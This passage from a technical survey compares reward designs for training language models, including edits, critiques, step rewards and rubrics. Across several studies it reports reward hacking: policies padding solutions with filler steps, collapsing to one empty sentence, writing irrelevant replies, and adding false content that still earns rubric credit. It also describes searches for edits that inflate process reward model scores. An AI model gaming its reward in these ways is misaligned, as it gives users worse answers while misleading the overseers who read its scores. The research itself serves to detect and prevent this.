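Human evaluators preferred the refinement chosen by the language model to a randomly selected one only 56 percent of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65 percent. The longer refinements may have covered more of the post, or the evaluators may have liked length for its own sake. In either case, the model's choices missed much of what the evaluators valued.

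### Scores for the changed words

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on the differences between an answer and its edited version. They took the worse answer from each preference pair in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating training on human feedback, and had Claude-2 improve it with as few changes as possible, though the paper proposes this as a task for human annotators.

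Their example is a question about the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. Part of the edit changes one word:

- **Original:** The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron.
- **Edited:** The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and aluminum.

The reward model gives every token a score, and the score of an answer is the average over its tokens. If we treat each word as a token, both sentences have ten. The first nine are the same and follow the same text, so they receive the same scores and cancel:

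R(edited) − R(original) = [r(aluminum) − r(iron)] / 10

The Bradley–Terry loss then raises the score of "aluminum" and lowers that of "iron". If these words score +5 and −5, the answers' scores differ by 1, and the edited version has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Nobody has to mark "iron" as false, because it is the only word that differs.

The cancellation is less tidy when the edit changes the length. If the edited version has 12 words and the original 10, the difference also contains the term

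(1/12 − 1/10) × (sum of the scores of the shared words)

The coefficient is negative, so training can favor the edited version by lowering the scores of unchanged words. Xu and colleagues remove this term from their derivation by assuming that the two versions are equally long and that unchanged words keep their scores.

Averaging also leaves the general level of the scores undetermined. Adding 1 to every word's score raises both averages by 1 and does not affect the loss. But PPO adds up the rewards within an answer, so a higher level would reward the policy more for writing longer answers. Xu and colleagues do not report how long their policies' answers were.

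The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy on the edited data. Claude judged both versions' answers against those of a reference model from OpenAI.

| Reward model's training data | Reward given | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | after each token | 51.6 ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs | once at the end | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Ordinary preferences | once at the end | 46.5 ± 1.8 |

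Nearly all of the improvement came from the edited pairs, and almost none from giving the reward more often. However, Xu and colleagues took the figure for the policy trained on ordinary preferences from the AlpacaFarm paper instead of training that policy themselves, so differences in training or judging could explain some of the gap.

The reward model trained on edited pairs chose the better answer 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the one trained on the original pairs. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the test pairs were also edited. If they were, the reward model may have learned to recognize Claude-2's edits. Two of the paper's three sample edits add a closing sentence, so a model could often identify the edited version by length alone.

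RLHF-V (2023) applies corrections to models that describe images, using corrected versions of the segments in which a model hallucinated.

### Rewards for the passages a critique mentions

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a critique instead of a corrected answer. GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that best support its praise or criticism. Tokens in praised phrases receive +1, tokens in criticized phrases −1, and all others 0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce the critique and the quoted phrases, and then serves as the reward model for PPO.

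Per-token scoring makes the penalty for an error depend on how much text the critic quotes. If we again treat words as tokens, quoting the whole sentence "The whole cycle takes about two weeks" from Answer A about the Moon would lower the policy's reward by 7 points, while quoting only "two weeks" would lower it by 2 for the same error.

Wang and colleagues also calculate how much the timing of the reward matters. If PPO discounts later rewards by 5 percent per token, moving a reward from the end of the answer to a point 20 tokens earlier makes it count 1 / 0.95²⁰ ≈ 2.8 times as much for the tokens before that point. The calculation holds PPO's predictions of future reward constant, but in practice those predictions can reduce this difference.

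They compared the method with ordinary preference training and with ILF on three tasks. The summarization task used Reddit posts from Scheurer and colleagues' dataset, and ROUGE-L measures how much the summaries overlap with human-written ones. The code column gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four tests. The last column gives the win rate as judged by a language model.

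| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code, % solved | AlpacaEval 2.0, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| Preferences, with DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| Preferences, with PPO | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| Text2Grad, phrases marked without reasoning first | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad was best on all three tasks, while ILF was about as good as PPO on two and worse on the third. With a Mistral model as the policy, Text2Grad again beat both kinds of preference training.

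The fifth row shows that the method depends on well-chosen phrases. When GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning about the answer, the resulting policy wrote worse code than the starting model. Labeling about 70 percent of the tokens in each summary, instead of about 30 percent, reduced ROUGE-L to 0.196, almost exactly the starting model's score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to labels on verbs and function words that had little to do with quality.

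Even in the full method, the reward model imitated GPT-4o imprecisely. On UltraFeedback, the general question-answering dataset, it found only 22 percent of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and only 46 percent of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's labels. As with human span labels, some of these mismatches may be harmless. When people checked 100 examples from each dataset, they accepted 82 to 94 percent of the annotations.

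Wang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's feedback on the summaries with human feedback. ROUGE-L fell only from 0.291 to 0.286, still above the 0.262 of ordinary PPO. This is encouraging, but ROUGE-L measures word overlap with one reference summary, which is a crude test of quality.

### A target for the unaided answer

A policy may use a comment to improve its answer and still make the same mistake the next time someone asks. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* studies this problem. In its experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers a question, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters writes a critique of up to 200 words, and the Llama model tries again. The tests measure only the Llama model's first attempt, without a critique.

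Rewarding both attempts with an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO taught the policy to use critiques, but usually did little to improve its first attempts.

The researchers' first remedy, self-distillation, uses the second attempt as training data for the first. It changes the probability of the revised answer given only the original question, in proportion to

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

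Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right. Each revision's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts, or 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the policy learns to give such answers without a critique. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions, which would make every weight zero even though the critiques had led to six corrections. A wrong revision would have a weight of −0.25, so training would make it less likely. Imitating only the correct revisions, which is close to ILF, doesn't penalize wrong ones, and it did worse in both tasks on which the researchers compared the two methods.

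An exact calculation would also correct for the policy having seen the critique when it wrote the revision. It would do this using the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. For whole answers to competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged about 142 in absolute value, so the correction would make training extremely erratic. The researchers leave it out and accept some bias.

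Their second method trains the policy to predict the critique of each of its answers, in addition to training it on rewards. Because every failed attempt comes with a critique, the policy can learn from failures. With rewards alone, if a share ε of attempts succeeds, estimating even one component of the update takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. The starting model solved 0.1 percent of the Binary Matrix puzzles in the experiments, which implies about a thousand attempts.

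The paper formalizes this for answers drawn from the starting model. It proves that if the critiques are varied enough, predicting them changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. The theorem does not show that these changes improve the answers, and varied but wrong critiques could also satisfy its conditions.

The table gives results for first attempts. The first five rows show percentages of correct answers, and the last two show scores from 1 to 10 given by language-model judges.

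| Test | Starting model | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO, both attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
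| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The policy trained on 19,800 examples of each puzzle and, for the mathematics results shown, on 103,000 problems. The gains are very large for two of the puzzles and small for mathematics. On Binary Matrix, applying ordinary GRPO to both attempts produced almost all of the improvement, so the new methods added little there.

A fair part of the gain probably comes from the size of the critic. The Qwen model has about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, and its critiques sometimes contain the solution. In one printed example, the critique lists every square on the path through a grid. In another, it gives the final answer, a sum. Replacing the critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct worked less well, which shows that their content matters. But the experiments did not include a policy that simply imitated the Qwen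 model's own solutions, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the comments and how much from having a stronger teacher.

The paper describes users' criticisms of chatbots as an abundant source of such feedback, but none of its experiments used them. Its authors expect that real comments would need filtering because they can be noisy or subjective. They also cite concurrent work by Hübotter and colleagues (2026) on feedback from code interpreters, such as runtime errors. This feedback is more dependable than users' comments and remains available after training.

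### Whether the preference baselines had the same budget

These experiments do little to show whether comments or comparisons give a better policy for the same money, which a project choosing between them needs to know.

| Method | Source of the text | Preference baseline | Annotation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | People | Reward model trained on comparisons | One comparison and one comment per post, but probably not equal time |
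| Minimal edits | Claude-2 | Published AlpacaFarm result | Same number of pairs, but the edits also rely on the original preferences |
| Text2Grad | GPT-4o | DPO and PPO on existing preference pairs, or on unit-test results for code | Not matched |
| Self-distillation and predicting critiques | Qwen model | None | – |

Text2Grad's annotations cost $72.65 in total at GPT-4o's prices, far less than human comments would. That is a good reason to use a language model as the critic, but the experiments then compare GPT-4o's detailed judgments with preferences from other sources. Relabeling the baselines' preference pairs with GPT-4o might have improved the baselines too.

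Only ILF relied on human comments in its main experiment. Wu and colleagues came closer to an equal test, since their workers spent about the same time marking errors as comparing outputs, but they tested span labels rather than comments.

### The editor's taste

An edit can correct a mistake or replace one acceptable phrase with another, and the reward model is trained on both in the same way. Changing "iron" to "aluminum" corrects a fact, but Claude-2 also changed "real or fake" to "real or artificially generated" in an explanation of machine learning. Xu and colleagues' method then gives "fake" a lower score in that context, although nothing was wrong with it.

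Claude also judged the trained policies, so its judgments may partly reflect a preference for the style they learned from Claude-2. Human editors also impose their own preferences, as they did in the early rounds of HelpSteer3. One remedy would be to show other people both versions without saying which was edited, and keep only the edits they prefer.

Comments make some of this easier to detect. If a comment mentions only the error, a reader can see that it didn't call for a change of style elsewhere. ILF's selection step checks whether a refinement follows the comment, but not whether it also changes things the comment didn't mention.

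### Training on nearly identical versions

Minimal edits isolate a fault, but they can also make training unstable. DPO measures how much the log-probability of each answer has changed since the start of training, and it rewards the policy for increasing the better answer's change relative to the worse one's. If the better answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the worse one's falls by 5, the gap grows by 3 and the loss improves, even though the policy has become less likely to write either answer. When two answers share nearly all their words, an update that makes one less likely tends to do the same to the other. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than both. CH-Wang and colleagues saw standard DPO badly degrade a policy trained on stepwise edits. Also training the policy to imitate the better answer would counteract the fall in that answer's probability.

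A reward model that averages token scores has a different problem. If an edit changes one word of a 100-word answer, the two versions' average scores differ by only a hundredth of the difference between the two words' scores. To give the edited version a 73 percent chance of being preferred, the two words' scores would have to differ by 100, compared with 10 in the ten-word sentence. Such extreme scores could make a few words dominate PPO training. Xu and colleagues report no such instability, and PPO with token rewards reached its best result in two hours instead of four. However, Claude-2's edits often changed many words at once, which would have kept the scores more moderate.

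### Where the target for gaming moves

ILF trains the policy to imitate selected refinements, so there is no reward model for the policy to exploit during training. But the selection step still picks the highest-scoring of five refinements, and any bias in that score passes into the training data. ILF's best result also used a reward model to choose among 64 summaries. If a commenter misses a fluent but false claim, the claim is likely to survive refinement and the policy will learn to repeat it. Over several rounds, the remaining faults would increasingly be those that commenters overlook.

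Text2Grad uses a learned reward throughout training, so the policy can increase its reward by writing phrases that the reward model tends to rate highly, and by making those phrases longer. The code tests provide an independent check because a program either passes or fails. The policy's average on these tests rose from 61.1 to 66.1 percent, so it learned more than how to get a higher score from the reward model.

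A misleading critique does limited harm under self-distillation when a program checks the answers, as in the puzzles and mathematics problems, because a wrong revision earns no reward. Critique prediction is also hard to exploit. Its loss treats the policy's answer as fixed, so training does not reward the policy for writing answers whose critiques are easy to predict.

Creative writing has no such check, so a language-model judge supplied the reward. The researchers also trained without a drift penalty. Self-distillation raised the score by 4.6 points on LitBench, whose stories it trained on, but by only 1.0 on WritingBench. GRPO without critiques also gained more on LitBench (2.6 points) than on WritingBench (0.2). WritingBench covers many kinds of writing besides stories, which may explain much of the difference. But a similar gap would appear if the policy had learned the LitBench judge's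 preferences, and the experiment did not have people read the stories.

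## How span, step and multi-part rewards hold up under strong optimization

Many of the training runs described so far were too short to show whether a reward resists gaming. Testing this properly requires training for longer and comparing the proxy reward with a more trusted measure along the way.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues designed the standard test for preference-trained rewards. A reference model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labelers. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the comparisons and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

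They measured the amount of optimization by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With the starting policy's score set to zero, the reference score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets how fast the reference score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. If the score peaks at a KL of 10, the formulas predict that it returns to zero at a KL of 40 for best-of-n and about 74 for reinforcement learning. Past that point, the policy's reference score is lower than the untrained policy's, even though its proxy score is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000.

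The constants α and β are useful for comparing kinds of feedback. Gao and colleagues link α to random noise in the proxy, and β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Finer labels could help with either. For best-of-n, halving β would double both the highest reference score and the distance d at which it occurs.

In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A drift penalty did no more than stopping early would, since at a given KL it raised the proxy score but not the reference score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

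They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Results from mathematics give reason to doubt that this holds across label formats, so a format that makes a reward model more accurate may not make it harder to game.

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the reference. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality. CH-Wang and colleagues used their edited pairs with such methods, so longer training on those pairs could also lead to overoptimization.

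### Several scores, each with its own limit

When Wu and colleagues removed one of their three category-specific reward models, the policy exploited the other two. Keeping all three may not prevent exploitation, because each is a proxy that training can over-optimize. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with a reward made of two scores.

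The researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two scores. One, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The reference score averaged other automatic measures of the wording's quality and diversity.

When the policy trained on either score alone, the reference score rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the value at which a score stops being useful its "proxy point". Their estimate of the best combination of the two scores differed from the proxy points they had found separately.

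For example, suppose scores for completeness and politeness both rise with length, and replies are best at 40 words. In separate runs, the policy uses all 40 words for one quality. When it trains on both, the 40 words have to serve both qualities, so each score is lower at that length. Score limits taken from the separate runs would therefore be too high and would encourage padding.

To enforce the limits, Moskovitz and colleagues replaced fixed weights with weights that change during training. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each score at its proxy point. A score's weight increases while the score is below that point and decreases while it is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down, whereas a fixed positive weight would keep rewarding increases.

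This method reached a higher reference score than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Limits set 10 percent too low made the policy improve sooner but level off at a lower score, and limits set 10 percent too high also worsened the results. Limits that accounted for the correlation between the scores worked better than limits found separately for each score.

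The experiment used one small model, two automatic scores and no human ratings. The researchers needed the reference score to find the limits, and then judged the results by the same score. The method therefore depends on having a trusted measure during development, such as periodic human ratings.

Moskovitz and colleagues also note that their procedure guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this weakness theoretically. But its constraints set minimum scores, so they would not stop a score from rising too far.

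Limits can also be used with a single reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same method to a single learned reward model. But separate scores can each have their own limit, whereas with a single score, developers would have to stop raising every quality as soon as one began to suffer.

### Step labels in mathematics

The best evidence about rewards made of many small parts comes from mathematical reasoning. Researchers label each step of a solution as right or wrong and use these labels to train a process reward model, which scores steps instead of whole solutions. A program can check the final answer, so they don't need another reward model as the reference.

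*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions using either a label for each step, a single verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. A large step-level reward model supplied the step labels and the overall verdicts. Each trained model then picked one of 500 solutions to each problem. The models trained on step labels did significantly better at every amount of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8 percent over outcome labels.

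This is a fairly demanding test, because picking the best of 500 corresponds to a KL of about 5.2, near the top of the range on which Gao and colleagues based their best-of-n formula. However, the comparison held the number of solutions equal but not the cost of labeling them.

Best-of-n sampling also chooses only among solutions the starting model already writes, whereas a policy in training can learn new kinds of solutions that score well for the wrong reasons. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that policies could earn very high rewards by repeating unnecessary steps. This padding problem arises whenever each faultless segment earns a positive reward.

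The paper proposes two remedies, both used alongside a reward for the correct final answer. "Clip" limits the scores so that most steps earn nothing and only poor steps lose reward. "Delta" rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed, and repetition cannot keep raising the total.

### Sum, mean and minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the hacking of step rewards to adding them up, and use the lowest step score instead. If a reward model scores steps from 0 to 1 and gives 0.95 to filler such as "Let us check this again," each repetition adds 0.95 to the sum but cannot raise the minimum.

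| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.50 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| One wrong step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 2.80 | 0.700 | 0.20 |
| One wrong step and 4 filler steps | the same, then 4 × 0.95 | 6.60 | 0.825 | 0.20 |
| One wrong step and 10 filler steps | the same, then 10 × 0.95 | 12.30 | 0.879 | 0.20 |
| One filler step and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.95 |

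With the sum, a single filler step puts the wrong solution ahead of the correct one. With the mean it takes ten, and with the minimum no amount is enough. But the last row shows a different weakness, which is that a solution made only of filler beats the correct one under both the mean and the minimum.

The choice between summing step rewards and taking their minimum also affects which steps training encourages. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a solution has three high-scoring planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. With the sum, training makes the planning more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving the problem. With the minimum, all steps become less likely, especially the first wrong one.

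In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation that gives nearly all the weight to the lowest scores. With their settings, adding ten filler steps would raise the reward of the wrong solution in the table only from 0.203 to 0.207.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
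|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step rewards, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
| Check of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step rewards | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step rewards, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

(Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 percent for the minimum alone, but its five test scores average 48.3.)

Training with the sum collapsed after 25 steps. With the minimum, the policy did about as well as with answer checks and took about 30 percent as many steps to reach the same accuracy. But it too began to hack the reward around step 270, when the step rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy was writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The averages in the table come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't include this decline.

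Cheng and colleagues explain that their process reward model scores each step without seeing the steps after it, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if no solution follows. They consider this failure unavoidable when the model is used alone, but found that checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

The combination also raised average accuracy by 5 points, but almost all of this came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. With two other starting models, the gains over the minimum alone were 2 and 3 points. But in another run, with the step rewards doubled, training collapsed after the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were correct.

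### Attacks on process reward models in 2026

More recent tests confirm that the minimum protects against padding but not against empty solutions. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, replaced the final answer with a wrong one, and searched for edits that nevertheless raised the score. Appending m steps with an average score of u to k steps with an average score of r changes the mean by

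m / (k + m) · (u − r)

Appending filler that scores above the existing average raises the mean, but appended text can never raise the minimum. The search found 44 successful edits against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model when the reward was the mean, and one when it was the minimum. Sentences claiming to verify the wrong answer worked well, but so did filler with no content.

On the harder problems of MATH-500, the search found 41 successful edits when the reward was the mean of the step scores and 19 when it was the minimum. The largest increase was 0.232 with the mean and 0.020 with the minimum. Another process reward model was much less vulnerable, with no increase above 0.005, so the risk depends on both the model and how developers combine the step scores.

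Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the Qwen model on edits that had fooled it. A new search succeeded on 4 to 7 percent of held-out problems, down from 15 percent. The largest remaining score increases were still about two thirds as large as before. All of these edits came from a short list of templates, but a policy in training would not be limited to them.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies directly against two process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with no reward for correct answers. One of the reward models, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, and its last estimate served as the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 percent.

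The other was the Qwen process reward model that Shihab and Afrin had tested, with the minimum step score as the reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. An automated search for text that inflates rewards had failed against this reward model, so its resistance to direct attack did not predict how it would hold up in training.

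To see what the Skywork reward model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. By this measure, 43 percent of the gain came from style. A larger Skywork model scored ordinary solutions only 0.02 lower on average after rewording, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The other 57 percent of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

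Hacking was especially likely in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. Cheng and colleagues started with a stronger model and saw real improvement before hacking began. Tiwari and colleagues also did not train the same policy on a preference-based reward, so their results cannot show that step rewards are worse than preference-based ones.

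Single-score reward models have similar weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight of them on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and an answer that exploits one of 13 known reward-hacking patterns. It reports severe failures on some patterns.

### From solution steps to sentences

Sums, means and minimums work the same way for sentence rewards as for step rewards. Wu and colleagues add up their sentence rewards, so here too a model can raise its total reward by padding its response whenever the relevance model scores the padding positively.

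Taking the minimum score is harder to justify for prose than for proofs, because one irrelevant sentence does not ruin an explanation the way one invalid step usually undermines the rest of a proof. Answer B about the Moon would receive the score of its sentence about astronauts, and adding ten more sentences like it would not lower that score. The minimum may suit serious factual or safety errors better than faults of style or relevance.

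Taking the minimum score also makes false alarms more harmful. If errors are independent, a reward model that wrongly flags 5 percent of good sentences will flag at least one sentence in 19 percent of faultless four-sentence answers and in 64 percent of faultless twenty-sentence answers. The policy would then learn to write very short answers. This risk is probably greater for prose, because people often disagree about which passages are faulty.

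Cheng and colleagues' most effective safeguard was checking some final answers, which has no direct equivalent for open-ended questions. A learned completeness reward could discourage empty answers, as Wu and colleagues' does, but the policy could exploit that reward too. Human verdicts on a tenth of the prompts might work better, though they would cost more than an automatic check and wouldn't catch errors that the annotators overlook.

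Process reward models can miss that an opening leads nowhere, but this flaw may be easier to avoid in prose. Wu and colleagues' reward models have access to the complete answer when they score each sentence, so they could in principle detect such openings. They would still need training examples in which annotators marked those openings as faulty.

### Equal label budgets on the same curve

The most direct test would compare span-trained and preference-trained rewards on a reference curve at equal label cost, but none of these studies does this. *Let's Verify Step by Step* comes closest, but it matched the number of solutions instead of the label cost, and it tested selection among existing solutions, not policy training.

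In Wu and colleagues' study, marking errors and comparing answers each took workers about 6 minutes per question, so a project could match annotation time by covering the same questions in both formats. With 300 hours for each format, it could cover 3,000 questions. It could then train one policy on each reward until quality had clearly begun to fall, measuring quality at regular intervals. A third policy should receive the preference-based reward sentence by sentence, to separate the benefit of the error labels from that of more frequent rewards.

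The choice of reference would need care, because one that adds up sentence scores would favor span labels and one trained on comparisons would favor comparisons. Overall verdicts from people who had not supplied the training labels would be fairer, especially if those people could check facts. If the policy trained on span labels reached a higher peak quality, span labels would be the better use of the budget. If its quality also started to fall only after it had moved further from the starting model, span labels would have made the reward harder to game.

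## How rubric rewards hold up under strong optimization

Unlike sentence and step rewards, a rubric counts each criterion only once, however often the answer meets it, so a policy can't raise its score by repeating a good sentence. But it can still raise its score by adding material that meets more criteria, even if the additions make the answer worse.

### How a worse answer can score higher

A rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge marks as met. Suppose a policy explains the Moon's phases correctly in two sentences, including the length of the cycle, and then adds a paragraph:

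"The main phases are new moon, first quarter, full moon and last quarter. At new moon, the Earth's shadow covers the Moon. Eclipses don't happen every month because the Moon's orbit is tilted."

The middle sentence repeats a common misconception that contradicts the correct explanation before it, so the answer is now worse. The table shows both versions' scores under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used.

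| Criterion | Weight | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the lit half | 1.0 | met | met |
| Gives the right cycle length | 0.7 | met | met |
| Names the four main phases | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Mentions the tilt of the Moon's orbit | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Contains no false statement | 0.9 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 | 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75 |

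The score rises even though the judge detects the false sentence. More false sentences would not lower the score, because the answer has already failed the accuracy criterion.

If the judge misses the false sentence, the score rises to 1. With a more careful judge it would rise only to 0.75, which still favors the worse answer. If the rubric has no criterion for accuracy, the score rises from 0.63 to 1, and a more careful judge would make no difference.

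### Gains over holistic scores

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a baseline in which a judge rated each answer on a numerical scale. They report relative improvements of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, compared checklist scores with other training signals, including existing reward models trained on preferences. Only the checklists improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five benchmarks. The gains over the starting model included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test instruction-following, and 3 points on Arena-Hard.

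Most of these tests resemble the training signal. HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, and the instruction-following tests check requirements one at a time. The results therefore show that rubric training helps a policy meet written criteria, including criteria it was not trained on, but they are weaker evidence about qualities that no criterion covers. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where questions have fixed right answers.

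### When the judge gives undeserved credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large dataset of automatically generated criteria.

The researchers ran the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

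Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified new credits, which are criteria that the training judge marked as met at that check but not at the previous one. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it. The table gives the weighted share of new credits that were wrong.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
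| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, so the high starting figures are not themselves evidence of gaming. The share of wrong credits would also rise if the policy's real progress merely slowed.

But the weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

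HealthBench provided a check with different rubrics and a different judge. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even the policy trained with the weak judge ended above its starting score, and its decline was much milder than the collapses seen with step rewards.

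The researchers used language models to classify 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs:

- **Partly met criteria (36 percent).** The judge accepts an answer that gives the length of the Moon's cycle when the criterion also asks for its starting point.
- **Unstated content (35 percent).** The judge credits a claim or a reason that the answer only implies.
- **Loose matching (29 percent).** The judge accepts a related idea, or any mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

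(The Moon example is an illustration, not from the paper.) The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. This suggests improving rubrics by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what the answer must say.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The same researchers then tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without.

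The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging without it. The same three models made both sets of judgments, so a more capable judge would probably not resolve the conflict.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
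|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had also grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

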